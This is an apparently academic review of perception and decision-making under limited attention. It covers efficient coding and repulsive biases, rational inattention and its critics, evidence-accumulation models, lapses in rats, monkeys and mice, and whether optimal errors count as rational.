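*A Bayesian observer model constrained by efficient coding can explain "anti-Bayesian" percepts* (Wei and Stocker, 2015) predicts that perception often leans away from the stimuli an observer knows to be common, rather than towards them as it did for the person judging lines. Wei and Stocker had derived the effect three years earlier in *Efficient coding provides a direct link between prior and likelihood*.

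In their model, a population of neurons conveys as much mutual information about the stimulus as it can within a limit on its total activity. The best code is most precise for the most common stimuli. It is equivalent to recording each stimulus as a percentile, the share of stimuli below it, with equal noise across the percentile scale. The observer then applies Bayes' rule and reports the average of the stimuli that could have produced the signal.

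Suppose that tilts from vertical follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10°, so small tilts are common and large ones rare. A line tilted by 6.9° is at the 50th percentile. If the observer's signal is also at the 50th percentile, but noise could have shifted it by 20 points either way, then as far as the observer can tell, the line is equally likely to be at the 30th, 50th or 70th percentile. These correspond to tilts of 3.6°, 6.9° and 12.0°, which average 7.5°. The observer therefore overestimates the tilt, away from the common values near vertical. On other trials noise does shift the signal by 20 points, and including those trials raises the average estimate to 8.5°.

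Equal ranges of percentiles span different numbers of degrees, which pushes the estimate toward the rare side. Twenty percentiles cover 3.4° on the common side of the line but 5.1° on the rare side. The calculation already includes the prior, because equal ranges of percentiles are equally common by definition, so the prior doesn't pull the estimate back.

Natural scenes contain more horizontal and vertical edges than oblique ones, and people see lines near horizontal or vertical as more oblique than they are. Wei and Stocker's model reproduced this bias using edge frequencies that other researchers had measured in photographs. It also predicted about 1.5 times as many neurons tuned to horizontal and vertical as to oblique orientations, close to the ratio in cats and monkeys. Because the frequencies came from photographs, this test avoids the circularity of inferring a loss function from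 the same errors it is meant to explain.

The model also predicts opposite effects from noise in the neurons and noise in the picture. Neural noise, measured in degrees, varies with orientation, and this pushes the estimate away from horizontal or vertical. Scattering the orientations in the picture blurs the signal equally on both sides, which gives the prior more weight and moves the estimate back towards horizontal or vertical. Experiments had found a smaller bias with noisier pictures.

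### What decides the direction

Prat-Carrabin and Woodford, in *Bias and variance of the Bayesian-mean decoder* (2021), give a general formula for the average error when noise is small:

average error at x ≈ [ p′(x)/p(x) − J′(x)/J(x) ] / J(x)

Here p(x) is how common stimulus x is, and J(x) is the Fisher information of the signal, which measures how precisely the observer encodes x. The first ratio pulls estimates towards common stimuli. The second pushes them away from stimuli that the observer encodes precisely, because a stray signal is more likely to have come from a stimulus whose signals scatter widely.

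In the rate–distortion account of line lengths, J is the same for every length, so only the pull remains and estimates shrink towards the mean. In Wei and Stocker's model, J is proportional to p², so the push is twice as strong as the pull. Both theories use mutual information, which is constrained in the rate–distortion account and maximised in Wei and Stocker's model.

Prat-Carrabin and Woodford worked out the best allocation of precision for several other goals, all under the same limit on the code:

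| Goal of the code | J is proportional to | Bias near common values |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the stimulus with the smallest squared error | p^(2/3) | Towards them |
| Minimise the average difference needed to tell two stimuli apart | p | None |
| Pick the larger of two stimuli and earn its value | p^(4/3) | Away from them |
| Pick the larger of two stimuli for a fixed prize | p² | Away from them |
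| Maximise mutual information | p² | Away from them |

The more small errors matter relative to large ones, the more precision should go to common stimuli. If choosing the larger number earns a fixed prize, picking 50 over 51 loses as much as picking 10 over 90. With squared error, a small mistake matters very little, so precision should be spread more evenly to avoid large mistakes about rare stimuli.

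An experiment by Brayanov and Smith supports the idea that the direction of bias depends on the task. People's judgements leaned away from their expectations when they compared the weights of two objects, but towards them when they estimated a weight. The orientation experiments are harder to reconcile with this. People adjusted a reference line until it matched the one they saw, which is closer to estimating a value than to picking the larger of two. Yet their errors leaned away from common orientations. The precision of orientation coding probably reflects a lifetime of different tasks rather than the one in the experiment.

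A Bayesian observer who reports its posterior mean can't be biased away from the prior mean for every stimulus. *Repulsion from the Prior* (2017) gives a short proof. The variance of the stimuli equals the variance of the observer's estimates plus the average posterior variance, so the estimates can't vary more than the stimuli. But they would vary more if the average estimate for every stimulus were further from the prior mean than the stimulus itself. Consistent with this, in Prat-Carrabin and Woodford's simulations with normally distributed stimuli, estimates were biased away from the mean for stimuli near it and toward the mean for stimuli further out.

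### Woodford's case against mutual information

Woodford accepts that people use limited capacity well but thinks Christopher A. Sims measured it the wrong way. His main evidence is a 1977 experiment by Shaw and Shaw. An E, T or V flashed at one of eight places around a circle, and people had to name the letter. They knew in advance how often letters would appear at each place. When all places were equally likely, three of the four people were about equally accurate everywhere. When two opposite places became more likely, those three became more accurate there and less accurate at the least likely places.

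Fixed noise can't explain this, because a letter's location gives no reason to change how one tells an E from a T. Mutual information can't explain it either. Under Sims's theory, people should ignore the location altogether, since only the letter earns anything. Even if they can't help noticing the location, they should choose the error rate e at each place to minimise

Σ π [ e − k h(e) ]

where π is the probability of that place and h(e) is the uncertainty about the letter that remains. Since π multiplies both the loss from errors and the saving in information, it doesn't affect the best error rate, which is the same at every place.

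Woodford's alternative limits the most information the channel could carry under any frequencies of the states, rather than the amount it carries under the actual frequencies. This maximum is Shannon's definition of a channel's capacity. Under this limit, the ability to read letters at a place takes up capacity however rarely letters appear there. Suppose there are two places and two letters, and someone is right 75% of the time at each place when a letter is equally likely to appear at either. If one place becomes three times as likely as the other, Woodford's limit implies an accuracy of about 81% there and 64% at the other.

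His theory fitted three of the four people far better than mutual information did, with a likelihood ratio above 10¹⁵ for each. Neither theory fitted the fourth. The evidence is striking but narrow, because it comes from four people and still depends on assuming that they can't avoid noticing the location.

Woodford also points to how eyes adapt to light. A white card sends a million times more light to the eye in bright sun than on a moonlit night, yet it doesn't look a million times brighter. When the loss is squared error and the limit is on mutual information, an observer loses nothing by using one fixed scale with equal precision at every brightness, because fine distinctions among rare brightnesses use little information on average. Under Woodford's limit, such distinctions waste capacity, so the scale should shift with the surroundings. In his example with a capacity of half a bit,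 the observer has three perceptions, roughly "dark", "medium" and "bright", and the same light can look bright in a dim environment and dark in a well-lit one.

### A circuit that minimises expected loss

Mutual information remains a useful limit in models of memory. Jakob and Gershman (2023), in *Rate-distortion theory of neural coding and its implications for working memory*, show how neurons could carry out the rate–distortion calculation. Each neuron in their simulated circuit has a preferred colour or angle, and neurons inhibit one another so that their firing rates add up to a constant. The rate of neuron i when the stimulus is x is

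exp[ −βL(x, i) + w(i) ] / Σ exp[ −βL(x, j) + w(j) ]

where L(x, i) is the loss from reporting neuron i's preferred stimulus. This is the choice rule again, with β in place of 1/k and w(i) as the logarithm of how often neuron i fires overall. A neuron becomes more excitable after it fires and gradually less so when it is silent, which brings w(i) to the right value without anyone computing it. The circuit also raises β when it is transmitting less than its capacity and lowers it when it is transmitting more.

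These two adjustments account for several findings about visual working memory. People remember each item less precisely when they have more items to remember, because the items share one capacity. They remember an item better if a cue shows that the experimenter will probably ask about it. Their answers also lean towards the previous stimulus and towards colours that appear often, because the neurons for those colours have become more excitable.

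The model's capacity is an average over time, so a gap between trials leaves more capacity for the periods when there is something to remember. Holding colours in memory for one second with a one-second gap allows twice the average rate, and holding them for three seconds with a 7.5-second gap allows 3.5 times. This could explain why people in one experiment sometimes remembered better over a longer delay, provided the gap was longer too.

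Jakob and Gershman fitted the model to one experiment and applied it unchanged to seven other data sets. The model outperformed an earlier neural model and two simplified versions of itself on all seven. It also predicted that the bias towards the previous stimulus would be stronger with three items than with one, and existing data confirmed this. They chose the loss function in advance instead of inferring it from the errors, which makes these results more informative than the fits to the nine identification experiments.

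The evidence from neurons is weaker. In recordings from two monkeys, memory was more accurate in sessions with a higher estimated β, but the correlation was modest (−0.32 between β and squared error). The monkeys were also more accurate after a large error than after a small one. The model predicts this if β rises when the circuit falls short of its capacity, but the monkeys might instead have concentrated harder after a mistake.

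The circuit encodes all colours with equal precision, so its answers are biased toward common colours and never away from them. Jakob and Gershman leave unequal precision for later work.

### Changing the stimuli and the task

Common stimuli attract estimates in some experiments and repel them in others, so an obvious test is to change which stimuli are common. In *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation*, Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025) showed 26 people arrays of black and white dots and asked what percentage were of one colour. The true percentages clustered around two peaks, one on each side of 50%, and estimates moved towards the nearer peak. If people's encoding had become more precise for the newly common percentages, as in Wei and Stocker's model, estimates would have moved away from the peak.

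Tong and colleagues also estimated precision separately from the prior. People were most precise near 0% and 100%, even though the common values were elsewhere. Their expectations had adapted within a session, but the pattern of their precision had not. This may explain why the dot and orientation tasks produce opposite biases. A lifetime of seeing horizontal and vertical edges could shape the code itself and produce repulsion, while an hour of unusual stimuli changes only what people expect and produces attraction.

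In *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, Prat-Carrabin and Woodford (2026) varied the range of numbers and used two tasks with different rewards. In the estimation task, 36 people saw a cloud of dots for half a second and guessed how many there were, losing money in proportion to the squared error. The number was drawn uniformly from 50 to 70, 40 to 80 or 30 to 90, depending on the condition. When there were exactly 60 dots, the standard deviation of the guesses was 4.2, 6.8 and 8.4 in the three conditions, so it doubled when the range tripled, even though the picture was equally hard to see each time.

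The imprecision was roughly proportional to the square root of the range, after allowing for noise in the response itself. In the other task, people saw five red and five blue numbers and chose the colour with the higher average, earning points equal to that average. The imprecision grew faster in this task, in proportion to the range raised to the power 3/4.

Prat-Carrabin and Woodford derive both powers from a single trade-off between expected loss and the cost of collecting signals. Suppose the brain collects n signals at a constant cost per signal, and each signal has to cover the whole range, which has width w. The imprecision is then proportional to w/√n. In the estimation task, the expected loss is proportional to w²/n, so the best n is proportional to w and the imprecision to √w. In the choice task, mistakes happen mainly when the two averages are close, which happens less often when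 the range is wide. The expected loss is therefore proportional to only w/n, so the best n is proportional to √w and the imprecision to w^(3/4).

These results are hard to reconcile with either version of Sims's theory. Under a fixed capacity, imprecision should be proportional to the range in both tasks. Under a constant cost per bit or the Fisher-information cost, it should barely change once the range is wide. People's behavior fell between the fixed-capacity and constant-cost predictions, as it did when Dean and Neligh raised the prize for judging red and blue balls. Because the dots appeared for only half a second, the results also suggest that people can adjust their precision without looking for longer.

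It is less clear that the reward explains the difference between the two powers, because the tasks also differed in other ways, such as using dots in one and written numbers in the other. A cleaner test would keep the choice task but pay a fixed prize for a correct answer. By the same reasoning, the best n would then no longer depend on the range, and imprecision should grow in direct proportion to the range. The model also requires each signal to adapt to the current range within a session. This is somewhat at odds with Tong and colleagues' finding that the pattern of precision stayed the same, although stretching a scale to a new range may be easier than reshaping it around two peaks.

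### Sampling until a boundary

All the models so far treat the evidence as arriving at once. In the drift-diffusion model, the standard model of evidence accumulation, a person keeps a running tally that starts at zero. At each moment the tally moves a little towards the correct answer, at an average speed v called the drift, and noise jolts it in either direction. The person answers "A" if the tally reaches a, and "B" if it reaches −a. If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

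accuracy = 1 / [ 1 + exp(−2av) ]

average decision time = (a/v) × (2 × accuracy − 1)

With a = 1 and v = 1, the person is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 time units on average. If the evidence is only a quarter as strong, accuracy falls to 62% and the average time rises to 0.98. Doubling the boundary then raises accuracy to 73% but increases the average time to 3.7.

This model can explain both findings about the red and blue balls. Errors cluster near the threshold if the drift is proportional to how far the number of red balls is from 50, and accuracy rises with the prize if people set the boundary further out when more is at stake.

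Hébert and Woodford show that sampling over time is closely related to rational inattention. They consider a person who chooses at each moment what evidence to gather and incurs an information cost as they gather it. In a broad class of cases, the best sampling strategy produces the same choice frequencies as a static rational inattention problem with a suitable information cost, such as the Shannon cost or their neighbourhood cost.

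In the Shannon case, each piece of evidence costs an amount proportional to the uncertainty it removes. Suppose someone begins with two equally likely states and stops when 73% sure of either. The uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.84, at a cost of 0.16 bits. If the person pauses at 60% confidence, the first stage costs 0.03 bits and the second 0.13, so the total is the same. The total cost depends only on the starting and final beliefs. The person could reach the final beliefs through many small steps or through one sudden insight after a long wait, and the choice frequencies would be identical.

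Choice frequencies therefore can't show whether someone accumulated evidence or received it all at once. They can't show how the evidence arrived either, but response times can help. Compare someone who receives a fixed stream of evidence, as in the drift-diffusion model, with someone who gathers a constant number of bits per second. The first person's average time is proportional to (2P − 1) ln[P/(1 − P)], where P is accuracy. For two states this is the cost that Pomatto and colleagues proposed, so paying for time in the drift-diffusion model is equivalent to paying their cost and not Shannon's. Here are the average times, measured relative to the time needed for 73% accuracy:

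| Accuracy | Fixed stream of evidence | Constant bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 1 |
| 88% | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 98% | 8.3 | 5.4 |
| 99.9% | 14.9 | 6.2 |

The two accounts are hard to distinguish at moderate accuracy, but reaching near-certainty takes much longer with a fixed stream of evidence. To see the difference, an experimenter would need to offer large prizes for easy questions and subtract key-press time from the response times.

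Response times can also show why accuracy rises with the prize. If people slow down by as much as a more distant boundary predicts, they are collecting more of the same evidence. If they become more accurate without slowing down, each moment's evidence must have improved, which would better support the idea that people choose the precision of their perception. If the boundaries are fixed and people don't initially lean towards either answer, right and wrong answers to the same stimulus should take equally long on average. But someone who doesn't know how strong the evidence is should require less of it as time passes, because a tally still near zero suggests that waiting won't help much. Slow answers should then be less accurate than fast ones.

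Response times are less useful when the stimulus disappears quickly, as Kornbrot's tones and Prat-Carrabin and Woodford's dots did. The extra signals in Prat-Carrabin and Woodford's model might come from more neurons firing at once rather than from more time. They cite a brain-imaging study that supports a change in the neural code itself. In that study, number-sensitive neural populations in the parietal cortex adapted their precision to the range of numbers, in a way that correlated with people's answers.

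## Lapses in rats, monkeys and mice

People and animals sometimes lapse on even the easiest trials, although signal detection theory and the drift-diffusion model both predict that errors will almost disappear once the evidence is strong enough. Rational inattention predicts these lapses because, if processing information takes effort, even a clear stimulus may not be worth identifying every time. But experiments on rats seem to show that inattention is the wrong explanation.

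### Where the curve stops short

Lapses keep the ends of a psychometric curve away from 0 and 1. The usual formula is

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) Φ[ (x − μ)/σ ]

where Φ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1, μ is its midpoint and σ is the sensory noise. The two lapse rates are γ, the height of the lower end, and λ, the gap at the top. If both are 0.1, the curve runs from 10% to 90%.

The standard explanation is that the animal sometimes doesn't pay attention and has to guess. The sum γ + λ is then the share of trials it ignores, and the split between the two depends on how often it guesses each way. An animal that ignores a fifth of the trials and guesses evenly would produce the curve that runs from 10% to 90%. Another common explanation is that the animal knows the answer but makes the wrong movement.

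### Clicks and flashes

In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* (2021), Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues trained rats to judge whether a one-second series of clicks, flashes or both was faster or slower than 12.5 per second. Rats earned a drop of water by going right for fast series and left for slow ones. Over 347,537 trials with 17 rats, the two lapse rates averaged 0.06 in total when clicks and flashes came together, 0.17 with flashes alone and 0.21 with clicks alone.

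Wrong movements should be equally common whatever the stimulus, so they can't explain these differences. Inattention might, because clicks and flashes together are harder to ignore. To test this, the researchers mixed in "neutral" trials, in which the clicks varied as usual but the flashes always came at 12 per second, which gave the rat almost no information. These trials were just as noticeable as the ordinary combined ones, and a rat couldn't tell them apart without attending, so inattention should have caused lapses equally often on both. Instead, lapses were more frequent on the neutral trials. This evidence is weaker, as the pattern held in only four of five rats.

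Pisupati and colleagues propose that the rats were exploring. An animal that always takes the option it believes to be best never finds out whether the other has improved. In their model, a rat is unsure how much water each side will give for each kind of stimulus. It draws a plausible value for each side at random from its beliefs, then goes to the side with the higher draw, a strategy called Thompson sampling. When the ranges of plausible values overlap, it sometimes picks the side it thinks is worse. If the stimuli are hard to perceive, the rat is less sure which stimulus earned its last reward, so its beliefs stay vague and it explores more.

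### Changing the reward on one side

The rats normally earned 24 microlitres for a correct answer on either side. Pisupati and colleagues raised the reward on the right to 36 microlitres for three rats and lowered it to 16 for three others. The explanations make different predictions:

- **Wrong movements:** neither lapse rate should change.
- **Inattention:** both should change. A rat that ignored the stimulus doesn't know whether it was fast or slow. If a bigger reward makes it guess "right" more often, it will make fewer errors on fast stimuli but more on slow ones.
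- **Exploration:** only lapses on fast stimuli should change, because a rat that knows the stimulus was slow has no use for the reward for fast ones.

The lapse rate for fast stimuli under the exploration model is

λ = 1 / [ 1 + exp(βr) ]

where r is the reward for going right and β is lower when the rat is less certain about the rewards.

Lapses on fast stimuli became less common when the reward on the right increased, and more common when it decreased. Lapses on slow stimuli didn't change. In another experiment, five rats also got water half the time when they answered fast stimuli incorrectly. Lapses increased only on fast stimuli.

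The researchers also included "sure bet" trials, in which a light showed where the water was. The rats went to the correct side at least about 99% of the time, whatever the rewards, so they evidently didn't just prefer the side with more water.

### Whether rational inattention escapes

In the inattention model that Pisupati and colleagues fitted, a rat has a fixed chance of attending and otherwise guesses. They also considered a version in which attention depends on the average reward across all stimuli. Rational inattention is more flexible than either because the agent chooses its whole confusion matrix, so a rat can take more care to avoid missing fast stimuli than slow ones.

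In the Shannon model, if q is the overall share of "right" answers, the lapse rate for fast stimuli is

λ = 1 / { 1 + [ q/(1 − q) ] exp(r/k) }

When the rat goes right and left equally often, this is the exploration formula with 1/k in place of β. The price of information has the same effect as uncertainty about the rewards. The models differ once the rewards are unequal, because the rationally inattentive rat then favours one side overall, which changes its errors on slow stimuli too. These are the predictions for rats that start with lapse rates of 10% at both ends:

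| Change in rewards | Exploration: fast | Exploration: slow | Shannon: fast | Shannon: slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right reward raised to 36 | 4% | 10% | 3% | 12% |
| Right reward lowered to 16 | 19% | 10% | 25% | 7% |
| Wrong answers to fast stimuli pay half the time | 25% | 10% | 42% | 5% |

The main argument against inattention therefore doesn't rule out rational inattention, which also predicts that most of the change will be at one end. The details fit the Shannon version less well. A rise from 10% to 12% would be hard to detect in the first experiment, which had 6,976 trials spread over eight rates, but a fall from 10% to 5% should have been visible in the last experiment, which had 34,292 trials. Pisupati and colleagues didn't fit the Shannon model, so there is still no direct comparison.

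The sure-bet trials, in which a light marked the water, are a bigger problem. If a bit of information always has the same cost, the rats should have lapsed about as often on these trials as when they had to judge the clicks. The cost must depend on how hard the stimulus is to read, as in the distance-sensitive costs that explain why errors cluster near a threshold. A cost that varies with the stimulus could also explain why the rats lapsed less with clicks and flashes together. If their lapses were evenly split between the two ends of the psychometric curve, the cost of information was about a third lower than with flashes alone. But a cost fitted separately to each condition only restates the lapse rates unless something else, such as the sensory noise, predicts it.

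### Errors left over from the last trial

Some lapses may come from the influence of earlier trials rather than from inattention or exploration. Gupta, DePasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*, studied 152 rats that heard clicks on both sides and had to choose the side with more. In their version of the drift-diffusion model, the tally starts closer to the answer that recent rewards favoured instead of at zero, as if the rat expected the correct side to persist.

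Suppose the evidence is so strong that a rat starting from zero would be wrong on 0.25% of trials. If it starts halfway to the wrong boundary, it will be wrong on 5%. These errors look random when averaged over all trials, although the previous trials partly predict them.

Adding these shifting starting points improved the model for 147 of the 152 rats. In a separate experiment with six rats that could answer whenever they liked, wrong answers were faster than right ones, as they should be if the tally often starts near the wrong boundary. The model also produces more apparent lapses when sensory noise is greater, so it offers another explanation for the different lapse rates Pisupati and colleagues found with clicks, flashes and both together.

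On average, though, only about 17% of the lapses varied with the outcome of the previous trial. Models that attributed the rest to inattention fitted about as well as models that attributed them to wrong movements.

Lapses can also come in runs. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Zoe Ashwood and others that attributes lapses in several rodent datasets to stretches of trials in which the animal is "disengaged" and favours one side. Medical Xpress' *Study finds that mice can alternate between different perceptual decision-making strategies* (2022) quotes Ashwood asking whether such states reflect exploration or a finite energy budget. An animal that disengages to save energy would be rationally inattentive in a broad sense, even if it never adjusts its attention from one stimulus to the next.

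### Monkeys that lapse more when they learn more

Ebitz, Sleezer and colleagues (2019), in *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses*, looked for exploration in a task with little perceptual difficulty. Two rhesus macaques chose among three pictures that differed in colour and shape. One colour or shape earned a reward, and the monkeys had to find out which. After 15 correct choices the rule changed without warning. The researchers defined lapses as errors in the last ten trials before a change, when the monkeys had already learned the rule, so these aren't quite the same as lapses measured at the ends of a psychometric curve.

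Ebitz and colleagues found that monkeys learned more in sessions with more lapses, the opposite of what we would expect if they lapsed because they were tired or inattentive. Over 89 sessions, the lapse rate correlated with how strongly the outcome of one trial affected the next choice (0.49). In sessions with more lapses, the monkeys also made fewer errors of sticking to the old rule after it changed (a correlation of −0.52), although this result was not statistically significant in the monkey with fewer sessions.

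The lapses were also informative. They were 1.7 times as likely as random choices to change only the colour or only the shape, which helps to show which of the two had earned the last reward. The monkeys made more errors of all kinds as a session went on, but the proportion that looked like lapses fell, whereas fatigue should have raised it.

The monkeys later gave themselves cocaine for six to seven weeks, and the researchers tested them when they weren't under its immediate influence. Lapses fell by 7 percentage points in one monkey and 4 in the other. Both monkeys stuck to old rules more, but their overall accuracy rose. Cocaine affects the brain in many ways, so the result doesn't identify exploration as the cause, but it suggests that lapses and flexibility have a common source.

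This exploration differs from the kind Pisupati and colleagues propose. Their rats explore when they are uncertain and stop when a light shows them the answer. Ebitz and colleagues think their monkeys explored all the time, even when exploring couldn't help. The difference may be smaller than it seems, because a monkey that has seen the rule change many times has reason to doubt that it still holds. But lapses didn't become more common as a change approached, so the monkeys weren't predicting when it would come.

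Ebitz and colleagues suggest that what looks like a failure of attention or memory may be the effect of exploration on behaviour, though they don't rule out attention altogether.

### Mice that adjust their precision

Grujic, Brus and colleagues (2022), in *Rational inattention in mice*, tested directly whether rewards change what an animal perceives. Seven mice saw two striped patterns and turned a wheel to choose the more vertical one. A correct choice earned strawberry milkshake, and a wrong one earned nothing. The researchers used three reward rules, with at least 20 sessions under each:

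| Rule | Chosen pattern nearly horizontal | Chosen pattern vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards | 5 microlitres | 5 microlitres |
| Vertical pays more | About 1 microlitre | 8 microlitres |
| Horizontal pays more | About 8 microlitres | 1 microlitre |

The correct answer was always the more vertical pattern, and the mix of orientations stayed the same, but the value of telling particular patterns apart changed. Choosing a pattern at 80° over one at 60° earned about 7.2 microlitres when rewards were larger for vertical patterns, and 1.8 when they were larger for horizontal ones. Choosing 30° over 10° earned 3.3 and 5.7 microlitres, respectively.

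The mice devoted a larger share of their precision to orientations near vertical when vertical earned the larger reward, and a smaller share when horizontal did. A simpler model that didn't assume optimal attention also gave lower estimates of sensory noise, at every level of contrast, when the larger reward was for vertical than when it was for horizontal. Fixed noise can't explain these changes, just as it can't explain why people judge red and blue balls more accurately for larger prizes.

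Grujic and colleagues then fitted a model in which the mice choose their precision to maximise reward minus a cost. This cost is proportional to average precision, whereas in the Shannon model it is proportional to mutual information. The model fitted better than a descriptive model with the same number of parameters. It also fitted better than a model with equal precision for all orientations, in every mouse and under every rule. Estimating the pattern of precision freely from the data didn't improve the fit. A model in which mice adjust their precision by trial and error did about as well, so the mice may not have calculated the best allocation.

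Under all three rules, the mice were less precise for horizontal patterns, although these were the most common. If coding depended on stimulus frequency alone, the mice would have been more precise for them. In the fitted model, neglecting common orientations is the better strategy when there is enough noise, including "late" noise that enters after the mouse has perceived the patterns.

The descriptive model fitted the mice's choices with a guess rate of about 9% of trials. When the researchers added guessing to the rational inattention model, the estimated guess rate was close to zero. The rational inattention model can therefore account for these apparent lapses without a separate guessing process, but its late noise may produce some of them. Mice answered more slowly and less accurately when their pupils were wide before a trial. In the model, this corresponded to more late noise, with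 no change in sensory precision. Grujic and colleagues connect wide pupils with exploration, so some of the errors in their model may be exploratory.

### Telling attention from exploration

Grujic and colleagues didn't fit a model of exploration, but such a model might explain much of what they found. If a mouse saw both patterns perfectly but explored according to the formula for the rats, and chose wrongly 10% of the time when the reward for a correct choice was 5 microlitres, its error rate would be 4% for a reward of 7.2 microlitres and 31% for 1.8. Without any change in its perception, the mouse would seem more precise near vertical when rewards were larger there.

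The rat and mouse studies therefore do less to favour one theory over the other than their titles suggest. They do show that errors on a stimulus change with its reward, so a fixed rate of guessing or wrong movements cannot fully explain them. The monkeys provide the best evidence for exploration, because under rational inattention there is no obvious reason for lapses to increase with learning. But that evidence comes from two animals following rules, and may not apply to judging clicks or stripes. The same animal could also both limit its attention and explore.

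Pisupati and colleagues suggest letting animals opt out, which could distinguish inattention from exploration. Suppose a rat can take a small, certain reward instead of answering. If it hasn't taken in the stimulus, it should often opt out, even on the easiest trials. If it knows the stimulus but wants to find out whether the other side is now rewarded, opting out wouldn't help, so it should keep making the same errors.

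## Whether an optimal error is a rational one

A rat that ignores a clear stimulus because looking isn't worth the effort will make mistakes, but avoiding them would cost it more than they do. This suggests an argument that a rationally inattentive agent errs without fault:

- Taking in information has a cost.
- The agent weighs this cost against the stakes and looks as closely as is worthwhile.
- It updates its beliefs correctly on what it learns, and gives the best answer in light of them.
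- No other way of looking and answering would therefore have served it better, so its errors are the best available.

The conclusion applies to a policy, not to a single trial. An agent that is right 73% of the time would have preferred to be right the other 27% of the time too, but no way of doing so was worth the effort.

*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) applies a similar idea to thinking in general, treating human cognition as the optimal use of limited computational resources. In responses published with the article, some commentators dispute whether using limited resources well is enough to make people rational.

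### What information costs

The argument needs information to have a cost, though not necessarily one measured by mutual information. Which errors are optimal depends on what that cost is. People who judge a screen with 60 red balls more accurately than one with 51 are wasting attention if the Shannon model is right, but they may be doing the best they can if similar screens are harder to tell apart.

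Hébert and Woodford doubt that the theorems behind mutual information in engineering also justify its use in a theory of attention. Those theorems assume that a sender can wait for a long series of messages and encode them together. Suppose someone has to report coin flips over a noiseless line so that the receiver gets 75% of them right. In theory this can be done with 0.19 bits per flip. A sender who handles each flip separately could transmit half of them and let the receiver guess the rest, which takes half a bit per flip. A sender who waits for three flips can transmit just the side that came up more often. The receiver guesses that side for all three and is right 75% of the time, for a third of a bit per flip. The rate approaches 0.19 bits only when the sender waits for very long series, whereas the listener D.P. had to identify each tone before hearing the next.

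Waiting isn't always necessary. A noisy line that gets a quarter of the flips wrong carries 0.19 bits per flip and delivers 75% accuracy one flip at a time. Gastpar, Rimoldi and Vetterli studied this kind of match between source and channel. A nervous system whose noise already suited its task could also avoid the wait. But in rational inattention the noise changes form whenever the payoffs change, and the coding theorems give no reason to think that a brain can change its noise this way without using extra resources.

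Matějka and McKay's justification, which counts yes-or-no questions, has a similar limitation. Finding out whether an event with a 10% chance has happened takes one question, although the entropy is only 0.47 bits. The average number of questions per event comes close to the entropy only if each question can cover many events.

Hébert and Woodford also compare information costs in a problem with normally distributed states where only one feature matters. Suppose a shopper cares only about how ripe a melon is, and riper melons tend to be larger. Under mutual information, the shopper's signal is about ripeness alone, so size has no effect on their errors. Under the Fisher-information cost, the optimal signal can mix ripeness with size, which leads the shopper to tend to overrate large, unripe melons, a mistake that would be wasteful under mutual information.

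### Deciding how hard to look

Before it looks, an agent has to know how common each state is, how much each answer is worth and how much attention every possible signal would take. It then has to work out from these how closely it is worth looking. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs many passes to solve this problem even with two states, and the Shannon model leaves out the effort of the calculation.

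*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) begins by asking, as the statistician Leonard Savage did in 1967, whether expected utility theory can allow for the cost of thinking without paradox. The theory implies that someone who bets on a remote digit of π should compute it, even if the work costs more than the prize.

The difficulty is an infinite regress. In an example of Lipman's, a person can take $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. Working out the answer is hard, so a realistic model should also include options such as testing the number on a computer. But the person may not know which test to use or how long it would take, and there are ways of finding that out too. It seems inconsistent to assume that someone who can't find the best action can find the best procedure for choosing one, and if we add procedures for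 choosing procedures, the same problem arises in choosing among those.

Lipman treats whatever a person hasn't worked out as uncertainty about which state is true, even when only one of the possible states is logically consistent. Thinking then consists of ruling states out. He starts with the available actions, adds every way of reducing the person's uncertainty about them, then adds every way of reducing the uncertainty about those new options, and so on. He proves that this process eventually reaches a set of options that another round wouldn't enlarge, though it may have to continue beyond all the finite rounds. The modeller, rather than the person, goes through these rounds to describe the situation fully as the person sees it. The person then picks whichever option looks best.

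This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that the person's errors are the best available. Lipman allows people's perceptions of their options to be completely inaccurate. Someone who thinks testing the number would take a year, when it would take a second, will settle for the $100. That is the best choice given what they believe, but testing the number would have been much better.

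Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, argues instead that a theory should explain what makes it rational to stop deciding how to decide, since people do stop in everyday life. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, answers that people face only the first few problems in the regress, because they can't deliberately control anything at the higher levels. Each problem has its own solution, which may be to do nothing. On a view that Thorstad describes, people monitor their thinking largely through feelings, such as a sense that an answer is right, and having such a feeling requires no further deliberation. This is a more realistic way to stop the regress than Lipman's, but a feeling can mislead people about whether another look would be worthwhile.

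Another reply is that evolution or learning has already solved the problem. Jakob and Gershman's simulated circuit produces the right response frequencies without calculating them, and Grujic and colleagues' mice may have adjusted their precision by trial and error.

This reply is convincing for problems that recur often in much the same form, because people need feedback to learn how hard to look, and the best amount of effort has to stay the same long enough for them to find it. But a habit that was optimal where it formed may work badly elsewhere. Biasing judgements towards the previous stimulus helps when the world changes slowly, but causes needless errors when an experimenter randomises the order of trials. Calling those errors optimal means judging them by a different problem from the one the person faces.

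### Knowing what attention is worth

Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, tested whether people know their own attention costs by offering them tools that make attention easier. If P is the chance of success, r the reward for it and c(P) the cost of the attention it takes, the best net payoff is

V(r) = max [ rP − c(P) ]

When the reward r rises slightly, the net payoff V rises at the rate P, the chance of success, because a small change from the best level of attention gains nothing. With a tool that raises the chance of success to P′, the net payoff rises at the rate P′. The most a person should pay for the tool is the difference between the two payoffs, so this amount should rise with the reward at the rate P′ − P. A tool that makes success 20 percentage points more likely should be worth about 20 cents more for each extra dollar of reward.

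The prediction holds whatever the shape of the cost function. It also holds for people who find the tool annoying, since a fixed annoyance lowers what they will pay by the same amount at every reward.

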